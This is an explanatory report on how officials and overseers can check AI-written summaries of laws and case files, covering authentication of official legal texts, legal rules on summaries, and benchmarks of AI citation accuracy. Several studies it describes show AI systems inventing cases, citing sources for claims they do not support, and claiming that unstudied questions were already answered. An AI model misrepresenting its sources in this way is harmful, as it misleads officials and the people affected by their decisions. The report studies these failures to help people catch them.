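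Under the American model act, a state may have several official formats, and authentication creates a rebuttable presumption. The EU regulation makes the electronic edition the law's only authentic form. The EU publishes in 24 official languages, and its courts treat the language versions as equally authentic. A summary can therefore agree with the English text and still misstate the law if the English wording is an outlier among the versions.

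Readers can check a file with CheckLex, an official online tool. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *CheckLex FAQ*, the tool verifies that the PDF's fingerprint (its hash) matches the one in the signature, that an authorised signatory issued the signature, and that nobody has falsified the signature file. If the file passes, the edition is guaranteed to be authentic and unchanged since it was signed. According to EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal*, the Publications Office began publishing each act as its own Official Journal in October 2023, so readers can verify a single act rather than a whole issue.

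The authentic text is often not the one a caseworker needs, because the Official Journal publishes amendments as instructions for changing an earlier text. *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/2056, Article 1* (2018), for example, replaces a paragraph of the 2013 regulation so that it requires a "qualified" electronic signature or seal instead of the original "advanced" signature. The version that the Official Journal published in March 2013 contains only the old requirement. The Publications Office's own FAQ also describes the signature in the old terms. An AI summary that did the same would have the outdated-version fault.

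Readers who want the current rule in one place use a consolidated text, which merges an act with its amendments. Its tags show which act each passage comes from, so it is well suited to tracing. But EUR-Lex states that consolidated texts are for documentation only and have no legal effect. To be certain of the rule, a reader must go from the summary to the consolidated text, then follow its tags to the acts published in the Official Journal.

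Even the authentic edition can change. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/741* (2024) allows the Publications Office to remove information to protect personal data or comply with a court decision. The office then issues a new version with a notice and keeps the original permanently in an archive with restricted access. A summary written before the removal might cite words that an overseer can no longer read.

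The same regulation changed the status of three older issues. The office had published them on paper because of system failures in 2013, 2014 and 2019, and EUR-Lex's *Official Journal* listed the paper versions as the binding ones. Since 14 March 2024, only the electronic versions have been authentic. Someone auditing an old decision may therefore need to check which version was authoritative when the official made the decision, as well as what that version said.

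France has published its *Journal officiel* only electronically since 2016, and its authentic text, like the EU's, consists of acts as passed. Canada gives its consolidated statutes more weight. Under section 31 of its Legislation Revision and Consolidation Act, a consolidated statute that the Minister of Justice publishes, in print or online, is evidence of the law, but the original statute and its amendments prevail if there is a conflict. This seems the most practical arrangement for people checking summaries, because a Canadian caseworker can rely on a readable, up-to-date text unless somebody shows that it is wrong.

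### The United States Code and the danger of replacing the source

The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject into titles. Congress has enacted 27 of these titles as statutes, and these "positive law" titles are legal evidence of the law. The others are editors' compilations of separate statutes. They are only prima facie evidence, meaning that courts presume them correct until somebody shows otherwise. The authoritative record behind them is the Statutes at Large, the chronological collection of laws as Congress passed them. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel edits the Code for the House of Representatives. According to its slides, *Positive Law Codification* (2026), Title 10, on the armed forces, is positive law, while Title 42, which contains the Social Security Act, is not, and the positive law titles make up only about 25% of the Code.

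The distinction complicates even a simple search for quoted words. Editors make technical changes when they fit a statute into a non-positive title, such as replacing "this Act" with "this chapter". A quotation can therefore match the Code exactly and differ from the statute, or the reverse. The changes are not meant to alter the substance, so such a mismatch is probably not an error. But an automatic checker that has only one of the two texts can't distinguish an editorial change from a misquotation.

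In principle, an overseer checking a summary of a Title 42 provision should go back to the Statutes at Large, but hardly anyone does because the current wording is so hard to reconstruct from them. *The United States Code*, by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, gives the example of section 1886 of the Social Security Act, which Congress has amended more than 40 times since enacting it in 1982. A reader would have to find every amendment in thousands of pages and apply them in order. The Office calls that impractical, and it's hard to disagree. People instead check against the Code and rely on the presumption that it is accurate. That is reasonable as long as the Statutes at Large survive and somebody can consult them when a discrepancy matters.

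In 1874 Congress enacted the Revised Statutes, which restated the laws passed up to December 1873 and repealed the originals, so the originals could no longer serve as a fallback. The new text was legal evidence of the law, but it contained numerous errors. When a House committee prepared a new code in the early 1920s that would again have repealed the underlying laws, the Senate objected. The compromise in 1926 was the present United States Code, which began only as prima facie evidence of the law and left the underlying laws in force. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the committee, wrote a note at the front asking readers to test the text and report mistakes because it was "only presumed to be the law."

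A derived text should not replace its source before people have had time and reason to test it. This lesson from the Revised Statutes, a restatement written by experts, also applies to an agency that deletes a recording once it has an AI summary of the meeting. The Law Revision Counsel now documents every replacement with tables that show which provisions each restated section came from and notes that explain the changes in wording. Readers can therefore trace the new text back to the old even after Congress has repealed the old one.

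### What authentication leaves open

Suppose the caseworker verifies the signature on the allotment statute, uploads the file to an AI tool and receives a summary that omits the exception for tenants with more than six months' arrears. The signature is still valid because it covers only the file. Signing the summary as well would prove only that the council had issued it.

A summary of Montana's own act shows how small such an error can be. The act presumes that an authenticated record is "an accurate copy of the legal material". PolicyRisk's *Montana HB 111* (2025), a plain-language summary on a legislation-tracking site, says that an authenticated record "is presumed accurate in court". Dropping the word "copy" changes the meaning. The presumption covers whether the file matches what the state published, but not whether the published code matches the enrolled bill, which prevails if the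 two conflict. A lawyer who read only the summary might not think to check the bill. A reader would have to compare the two sentences carefully to find the error, because no signature could expose it.

Authentication has the narrower benefit of letting an overseer rely on the verified text when a summary differs from it. With an unverified copy, the overseer would first have to rule out an error in the copy. To get this benefit, the agency has to keep the verified file. If a caseworker copies text from a signed PDF into a chat window, the pasted text won't match the file's hash, and nobody can later prove what the model received.

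### The syllabus of a Supreme Court opinion

Courts distinguished summaries from their sources long before AI. The US Supreme Court publishes most of its opinions with a syllabus, which summarizes the facts, holding and reasoning. Each syllabus opens with a notice that it is not part of the opinion and that the Reporter of Decisions, a court officer, prepared it for the reader's convenience. The notice cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906).

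That case concerned title to timberland, and part of the argument relied on the headnote to an earlier decision, *Hawley v. Diller*. The Court replied that a headnote is the reporter's understanding of a decision, and is neither the work of the court nor a statement of its decision. It added that this headnote misinterpreted the scope of *Hawley*.

The rule settles which text prevails and puts the risk of error on whoever relies on the summary. Montana applies the same principle to its code, in which annotations, section headings and editors' notes are not part of the law unless the legislature expressly adopts them. Some publishers of AI summaries use similar wording. Better Utah's *Uniform Electronic Estate Planning Documents Act* (2026), a page about a Utah bill, warns that AI summaries can make mistakes and leave things out, and states that "The bill text is the official version." It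 also states that staff have not yet reviewed the summary, which is more useful to a reader than a general warning because it concerns that particular summary.

A disclaimer on an AI-written article doesn't show readers where the mistake is. Citizen Portal's *Oklahoma enacts Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act to enhance legal materials access* (2025), an AI-written article dated 22 May 2025, has a disclaimer that refers readers to a video of the meeting for full details. The article's title is premature, because the legislature sent the bill to the governor that day and it became law a week later. No video of 22 May could show when, or whether, the bill would become law, so readers need the legislature's record of the bill's progress to check the title.

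Some states have given court summaries legal force, some of them by statute, as *Detroit Timber* acknowledged. West Virginia's constitution requires its highest court to prepare a syllabus of the points it decides, with the agreement of a majority of the justices. In Ohio, the syllabus alone stated the controlling law of a Supreme Court decision until 2002, when the court changed its rules so that the text of the opinion counts too. These summaries have authority because the judges who decided the case adopted the wording as their own. A caseworker who reviews and approves an AI summary of a judgment may make it more accurate but has no power to make it part of the judgment.

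### Certified copies and Rule 1006

American courts usually require an original or a duplicate when a party wants to prove what a document says. Rule 1005 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records, since a land registry cannot send its books to every trial. A party may use a copy if an official has certified it as correct, or if a witness who has compared it with the original testifies that it is correct. In both cases an identifiable person vouches for the copy's accuracy. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a qualified person certify electronic data by a process of digital identification, which in practice usually means comparing hashes. Software can do this comparison because a copy either matches the original or doesn't. A summary never matches its source in this sense, so it cannot be certified as a true copy.

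Rule 1006 allows a party to use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records too numerous for a jury to read, such as 50,000 bank transactions in a fraud trial. The party must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties for examination or copying at a reasonable time and place, and the judge may order the party to produce them in court.

Under an amendment to Rule 1006 that took effect on 1 December 2024, a court may admit a summary as evidence of what the underlying documents contain "whether or not they have been introduced into evidence". Before the amendment, some courts told juries that such a summary was not itself evidence, and some refused to admit one unless the documents were in evidence too. The documents must still be admissible. The advisory committee that drafted the amendment noted that a judge may exclude a summary that is argumentative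 or does not accurately reflect the documents.

A new Rule 107, adopted at the same time, covers illustrative aids, such as a timeline that helps the jury follow a witness. An aid is not evidence, and the jury normally may not take it into deliberations. The difference depends on how people use the document, and it applies well to AI summaries. A caseworker who uses a summary to find the twelve relevant pages of a transcript, and then decides from those pages, is using it as an aid, while one who decides from the summary alone is treating it as evidence of what the transcript contains. The instruction to judges in England and Wales to read the underlying documents in effect allows only the first use.

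### Where the comparison with an agency breaks down

Since the 2024 amendment to Rule 1006, a jury may decide a case from a summary without seeing the documents behind it. A caseworker who relies on an AI summary does something similar. In *United States v. Bray* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set out five conditions for using a summary as evidence under the rule's earlier wording. The table applies them to the AI summary of the allotment hearing.

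| Condition in court | The summary at the council |
|---|---|
| The documents are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. | The transcript has 80 pages. Reading it would take an hour or two, which is inconvenient but hardly impossible. |
| The documents are themselves admissible. | Nobody screens the file first. A summary of the whole file could give a clerk's misreading of the ledger the same weight as the ledger. |
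| The other parties have had a reasonable opportunity to examine or copy the documents. | The tenant can probably get the transcript, but has no reason to check it against a summary that the council has not disclosed. |
| The summary is accurate and not prejudicial. | No judge rules on this before the caseworker reads it. |
| A witness who supervised its preparation introduces it. | The caseworker can testify to the prompt and the pages checked, but not to why the model left out the January payment. |

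The third condition matters most. The opposing party has the documents, a reason to look for errors and usually a good idea of where to look. This helps most with omissions, which an overseer cannot find by following the summary's citations. The tenant knows about the January payment because the tenant made it. The tenant would object at once if shown the sentence "The tenant admitted owing seven months' rent", without any software and perhaps without opening the transcript.

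Usually nobody inside an agency is in this position. The official who requested the summary wants to finish the case, and the tool's supplier doesn't know the facts. The agency can require a colleague to review the summary, but the colleague has no stake in the outcome and doesn't know what happened in January. Storing the transcript where someone could open it would satisfy Rule 1006's wording about availability, but not its purpose.

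The closest substitute is to send the summary, with its citations, to the person affected before the decision. This works well for summaries of that person's own words or circumstances. It works much less well for summaries of the law, because a tenant without a lawyer is unlikely to notice that the council has overlooked an exception or used an outdated version of the statute. It would also delay decisions, and agencies would have to remove confidential information about other people. For routine decisions with small consequences, the delay and extra work may not be worthwhile. When someone could lose a home or a benefit, it is probably one of the less burdensome safeguards available.

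### What courts require of officials who decide from summaries

Courts have mostly allowed officials to rely on other people's summaries. The leading American cases arose after the Secretary of Agriculture held hearings that produced thousands of pages of evidence and then set maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that whoever makes the decision must consider and appraise the evidence, but that competent subordinates may sift and analyse it first. The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the record from time to time to get its drift. When the case returned in 1938, the Court set his order aside because he had adopted findings prepared by the government's own side without giving the market agencies a fair chance to learn of the government's claims and answer them, not because of how he had read the record.

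In 1941 the Court added that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he studied the record. American courts have since generally refused to question officials about their reasoning without a strong showing of bad faith. A person who suspects that an official read only an AI summary will therefore find it hard to prove this by questioning the official.

In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court of Australia held a minister's decision invalid because the department's brief had omitted submissions that the minister was bound to consider. The submissions came from a mining company, which had written to successive ministers about the location of a uranium deposit on land that the government was considering granting to Aboriginal claimants. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a departmental summary. But if the summary omits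 a material fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, and the fact is not insignificant, the minister has failed to consider it.

That reasoning would apply whether a civil servant or a language model wrote the brief. The agency is responsible for an omission, much as courts hold lawyers responsible for the AI-generated citations they file. The reasoning is also narrower than Rule 1006, because the omitted fact must be one that the law required the official to consider, and the court intervenes only after the decision, if somebody brings a case.

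The mining company could bring its case because it knew what it had written and could compare that with the department's brief. A tenant knows about the January payment but may not know that an AI summary exists. Data protection law might help the tenant in some places, as lawyers have argued about AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom. Even then, the tenant can check the summary only if the council has kept it.

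## Controlled tests of how well AI systems cite

Experiments are needed to find out how often AI summaries are faulty. In most experiments on citations, researchers give a system questions or documents, split each answer into statements, and compare every statement with the passage it cites. The results depend heavily on who does the comparing and how the researchers count.

### Citation precision and recall

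Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that many later studies have adapted:

> Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support
>
> Citation precision = citations that support their statements ÷ all citations

Every statement about the world needs support, even an obvious one. A judge uses Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test to decide whether a statement is supported. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

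Here is the count for a four-sentence summary of the allotment provision:

| Statement | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant has 28 days to appeal against a notice to quit. | s. 14(1) | Full |
| The council may not re-let the plot until the tribunal has decided the appeal, unless the tenant owes more than six months' rent. | s. 14(2), s. 14(3) | Partial from each, full from both together |
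| A tenant who appeals may go on using the plot. | s. 14(2) | None |
| The tribunal's decision is final. | None | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. Researchers often combine the two into a single figure, F1, which is low whenever either of them is low:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6

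Citation recall covers only the statements a summary makes, although its name suggests that it measures how much of the source the summary captures. A one-sentence summary that gave the rule in section 14(2) but left out the exception for arrears could therefore score 100% on both measures.

Scores from different studies are often not comparable either, even when they have the same name. For example, the cited source might support only the first half of the sentence "A tenant has 28 days to appeal and may go on using the plot meanwhile (s. 14(1))". The 2023 definition would not count this citation. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, would count it because the source has to support only one claim in the sentence. It also accepts support from citations in neighbouring sentences.

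In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people grade answers written by four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Those systems are long out of date. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected this was because some systems copied closely from web pages, which makes citations accurate but often produces text that doesn't answer the question.

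### Software as the judge

The 2023 audit needed 34 human graders. To avoid that expense, researchers often use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to judge whether one text implies another. *Wyvern* (2026), a paper on generating reports with AI, describes a typical version. To measure citation recall, the software joins all the passages cited for a claim and uses the NLI model to judge whether they support it. To measure precision, it counts each citation of a supported claim that either supports the claim alone or is needed for that support. Section 14(3) alone does not support the second statement in the table, but the statement is unsupported without it, so the citation counts.

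These scores are only as accurate as the NLI model's judgments. Ding and colleagues compared the output of eight automatic scorers with human judgments on several datasets of AI answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The table shows results for four of the scorers on two of the datasets.

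| Scorer | What it does | Short answers (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Counts shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore | Compares words by similarity of meaning | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| General NLI model | Judges whether the passage implies the sentence | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MiniCheck | A model built to check claims against sources | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The general NLI model was the best of the eight scorers on short answers but hardly better than chance on the long ones. Length alone does not explain this, because it was also the best on HAGRID, another set of long answers. None of the eight scorers stayed close to the best on every dataset, though MiniCheck was the most consistent. On the ExpertQA dataset, even the best scorer reached only 0.62. Choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets worked less well on a new dataset than using the same scorer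 throughout.

A large language model can also act as the judge. Ding and colleagues found that such a judge avoided the collapse on long answers, but it cost about a hundred times more, was not always the best, and could give different verdicts on the same sentence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight AI judges on citations chosen to be difficult, only 18.4% of which supported their statements. The judges' F1 scores for spotting support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were too small to show which judge was best.

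An agency that reads "95% citation accuracy" in a supplier's brochure should ask whether people or software judged the citations. If software did, the figure means little until people have checked the software's judgments on a sample of similar documents.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues considered automatic checking unsuitable for legal answers and graded every answer by hand. They tested three commercial tools that retrieve documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without documents. The tests ran from March to May 2024.

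The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so they could not select questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

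The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it makes a false statement about the law or the facts, or cites a source for a claim the source does not support. This definition covers much more than invented cases. A correct answer without citations counts as incomplete, as does a refusal.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. GPT-4's hallucination rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a roundup in a web journal for law librarians and lawyers.

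These rates apply to whole answers, so a single error is enough to fail a long one. Westlaw's 33% hallucination rate therefore does not mean that a third of its citations were bad. Its answers also averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for error.

Many of the errors would be hard to notice in a summary of a judgment. In the following three examples, the citation leads to a real decision on the right subject. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. It also attributed to the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* something the defendant company had announced about its own policy. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's highest court struck it down.

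Critics argue that the study no longer describes the tools lawyers use. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls it "an old and outdated study" and says it is foolish to cite it against vendors in 2026, because both legal tools and general models have become much better. A more cautious article, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), notes that the tests predate LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the August 2025 release of Westlaw's CoCounsel. The researchers had noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study.

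The critics are right that nobody should apply the study's percentages to a product on sale today, though their case would be stronger with newer figures of the same quality. The article on West and Lexis reports that Thomson Reuters disputed the results based on internal tests, and it quotes a complaint that the vendors had not made their data public. An agency can still use the study's definition of hallucination and its catalogue of misread judgments to test a current tool.

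### Invented cases in drafted documents

In a simpler experiment, Liu and colleagues at Princeton, who drew up the five categories of false citation in court filings, gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models. The models dated from late 2023 to November 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1, and each had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

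About 25% of the early GPT-3.5 models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase over the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The difference in error rates matters more for a whole document than for a single citation. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and a 49% chance at the higher rate. In practice, errors probably cluster, so fewer documents contain errors but some contain several. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

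The researchers call their figures a lower bound because they counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. They counted a citation to a real case as correct even if the case never decided the point it was cited for, the page number was wrong, or the quotation was altered. The true share of faulty citations in these documents is therefore probably higher than the reported rate.

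Other tasks could produce a lower figure than this experiment did. The prompts imitated documents that had already caused trouble, and the models had to find authorities to support an argument. A model that summarises an uploaded judgment has the text in front of it, so it should be less likely to invent a case. Its errors are more likely to be kinds that this experiment did not count.

### ChatGPT against legal products

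In the Stanford study, the specialised tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, though GPT-4 had no access to documents. By mid-2025 ChatGPT could search the web, and *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared it with the legal research products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. In July 2025 all four answered 200 questions about American law. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions using any research tools except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from.

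LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal AI products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, while the lawyers scored 71%. The products differed more in authoritativeness, Vals AI's measure of whether an answer cites relevant and valid sources, on which the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. One question required a survey of all fifty states. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered it correctly and completely but mostly cited a few public sources instead of the laws themselves, so anyone checking their answers would have had to repeat much of the research.

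The accuracy scores don't show what share of answers contained errors, because the graders gave partial credit. An average of 80% could come from many slightly incomplete answers or from fewer entirely wrong ones, so the scores don't support the claim in LLRX's roundup that roughly one answer in five contains errors. Partial credit also affected the lawyers' scores, because they tended to write short, correct answers that left out elements the graders were looking for.

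The choice of products limits the comparison. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. A vendor that expects a poor result has a reason to decline or withdraw, so the published scores may make the market as a whole look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

A randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, described in LLRX's roundup, compares AI-assisted work with unaided work more directly. In late 2024, 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those who used vLex's Vincent AI, which retrieves sources, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced invented material.

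### Tests of newer models

Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that some systems have largely stopped inventing sources, but omissions and overstatements remain common. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven AI research agents each searched five times for older papers on a heart protein. Five of the agents, including those based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations. But even the best agent found on average only 54% of the papers that experts had selected. The topic was narrow and the agents could list no more than twenty papers, so this figure may not apply to other searches.

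Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, whether anyone had already studied given research questions. For 40 of the questions the answer was no, because they came from newly accepted papers that the systems could not find. The systems claimed 43 times that an existing paper answered one of these questions or came very close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. The papers cited in the wrong claims were real and on the right subject, but they differed from the question in several essential respects.

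One question was whether a model could predict, from a handful of someone's past decisions, which personal information they would share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had already substantially studied this, but the paper it cited covered other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

When Zyskind had the same systems check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. They also upheld 230 of 245 correct claims in a related test with artificial questions, so they were not simply rejecting everything. The systems could therefore recognise most of these misrepresentations but still made them in ordinary answers.

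The problem does not seem to disappear as models improve. Across 22 models, the more capable ones were better at judging whether a question was open when they had to answer yes or no, but their ordinary answers fell further short of stating that judgment plainly. The questions were about research papers, so the rates may differ for law. But a lawyer who asks whether any case has decided a point needs much the same judgment, and a case that nearly decides the point may not count as authority for it.

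### Whether the model used the source it cites

All of these tests measure citation support. Testing citation faithfulness, or whether the model actually got its statement from the source it cites, takes a different kind of experiment. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which its developer had trained to give cited answers. They first collected its answers to ordinary factual questions. Then they added a few words from a cited statement to another passage and ran the question again. The original source was generally still available, so a model that cited passages for their content would probably have kept citing it.

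The model nevertheless cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

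They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, by counting how often the model cites the same passage without the added words. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the words added, the model still cited between 79% and 90% of these passages somewhere in its answer, but it had cited all of them before. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the added words caused every switch. Such switches occurred for 14% to 15% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

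Khan and Bhuyan then tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. The trained versions' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

The added words give the cartoon passage slight apparent support, so citing it may be a poor choice of source rather than proof that the answer came from the model's training. To find out more, researchers have to look inside the model, as van Dort and Heuss (2026) did in *How Do LLMs Cite?* with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. They ran the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other, piece by piece, to see which values made the model more likely to begin a citation.

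When the model was asked "What is the capital of Uganda?", an important early step was matching "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document. The model's internal representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. When the researchers strengthened the components involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed. Answering and citing therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

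Large commercial models may work differently, and these questions involved one fact and one short document. If commercial models rely on similar matching, long case files would be difficult for them. The tenant's name and the word "rent" may appear on nearly every page of the tribunal transcript, so matching them would not help much in finding the page that mentions the January payment.

A low support score is weaker evidence about where an answer came from. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test of scientific question answering, GPT-5.5 generally led the official ranking but scored only 0.417 on an automatic measure the paper calls citation faithfulness. The paper concludes that the model answered mainly from its training. That is plausible, but the measure only compares the answer with the cited text. Scoring errors could also produce a low score, as Ding and colleagues' audit shows.

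### Summaries of judgments, and what they leave out

Tests on legal documents come closer to what a court or agency would need. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from court judgments, listed the authorities cited on each issue, and explained why the judge cited them. Software first removed references that did not appear in the judgment. Annotators then found that about 80% of the explanations matched the judge's actual use of the citation. The corpus was small (N = 50), so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Even so, the result suggests that removing invented references still leaves many misrepresentations. Most of the citations that the annotators considered irrelevant to an issue were real references from the same judgment.

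To measure what a summary leaves out, a grader has to start with the source. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a study of Indian judgments, gave a law expert the full judgment along with AI summaries of it in English and Hindi. The expert rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved the important information and, separately, how consistent it was with the judgment. The expert also rated particular parts, such as the court's reasoning and its final ruling. These separate ratings distinguish a summary that misstates the ruling from one that omits it. The method is slow, and two experts may disagree about what is important.

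Automatic judges may not look for omissions at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines an AI judge that its authors had been using to check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of consultations. The judge's instructions said that information missing from the note was not an error and must not be flagged. Such a rule can be sensible, because every summary leaves things out and a judge that flagged every omission would be useless. But under the same rule, a judge would not flag the omission of the January payment from a summary of the tribunal hearing. Anyone relying on an automatic score should therefore read the judge's instructions.

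Long files make omissions more likely, because the system first has to find the evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared flagship models from six companies on questions with the evidence presented cleanly and with it buried. All six did worse when it was buried. Claude Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only four points and rose from joint last place to second. An agency that chose a model by its scores on clean extracts could easily choose the wrong one for 300-page case files.

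### Applying the results to an agency's own files

None of these tests estimates how often a particular agency's summaries will be wrong. Most benchmarks use public material and questions with known answers, whereas case files contain scanned letters, contradictory statements and facts that no outsider can verify. Error rates also vary by location. LLRX's roundup describes an experiment by Damian Curran and colleagues in which 2024 models answered questions about the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, so a tool's American scores may not apply to a British council's work.

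Precision and recall also give every statement the same weight. A twenty-statement summary that gets the hearing room wrong scores the same as one that gets the arrears wrong, but only the arrears error could deprive the tenant of the plot. These benchmarks also test the system without a human reviewer. A tool with a 5% error rate could do less harm than one with a 1% rate if caseworkers caught most of the first tool's errors but had stopped checking the second's.

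An agency can learn more by checking a random sample of its own summaries, but small samples prove less than people tend to think. Suppose the council checks 100 randomly chosen statements against their sources and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so the council can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 3%. If it produces 5,000 summaries a year with ten statements each, up to 1,500 of those statements could still be wrong. It would also have to repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model. Because the sample includes only statements that appear in the summaries, the check can't detect omissions. To find those, somebody has to read the whole file for at least some of the cases.

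## Tests of whether errors are caught, by software and by people

An agency that checks a sample of its own summaries counts only the errors its checkers notice, so it also needs to know how many they miss. Researchers test software by planting errors in documents and counting how many it finds. They know less about how well people catch errors, and much of the evidence on people is about whether they open the sources at all.

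### Planting errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues, who counted the false citations in legal documents drafted by ChatGPT, also built LePhantomCite, a benchmark for software that checks citations. The May 2026 version contains 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs filed in American federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The others are statements of what a case decided that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers checked these 300 statements by hand and found 42 correct.

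Half of the excerpts from briefs contain planted errors, with only one kind of error in any citation. To invent a case, the researchers changed the volume, series or page in a reference to an implausible value. To create a mismatch, they replaced a case's name or reference with that of another real case. They created wrong pinpoint citations by changing the page, for example from 514 to 511. For misquotations, a language model replaced a word or two with near-synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". For misrepresentations, the model rewrote the statement of law to be false but plausible. When the researchers changed a case's name or reference, they changed it throughout the brief, so a checker could not find the error by comparing its mentions.

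Planted errors are easy to score because the researchers know where the errors are. But they may differ from the errors that AI systems make on their own, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark also contains no errors of omission, because every error in it is attached to a citation.

### How the checking agent works

The best checker in the study is an agent, a language model that takes actions one at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. It first lists each case citation in the excerpt, with any quotation or statement of law that goes with it. It marks each item as correct, false or pending, and updates the list after every action. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, or search CourtListener or the web by keyword. It can also open an opinion and search or read the text. It can take at most 30 actions per excerpt.

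One brief cited "Evans, 1996 WL 451054", a Westlaw number. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, looked it up in CourtListener and found nothing. It marked the citation as pending, then searched the web and found a court document with the same number and the name Joy Evans. It then marked the citation as correct but left the cited page and the statement of law pending, because it had not seen the opinion itself.

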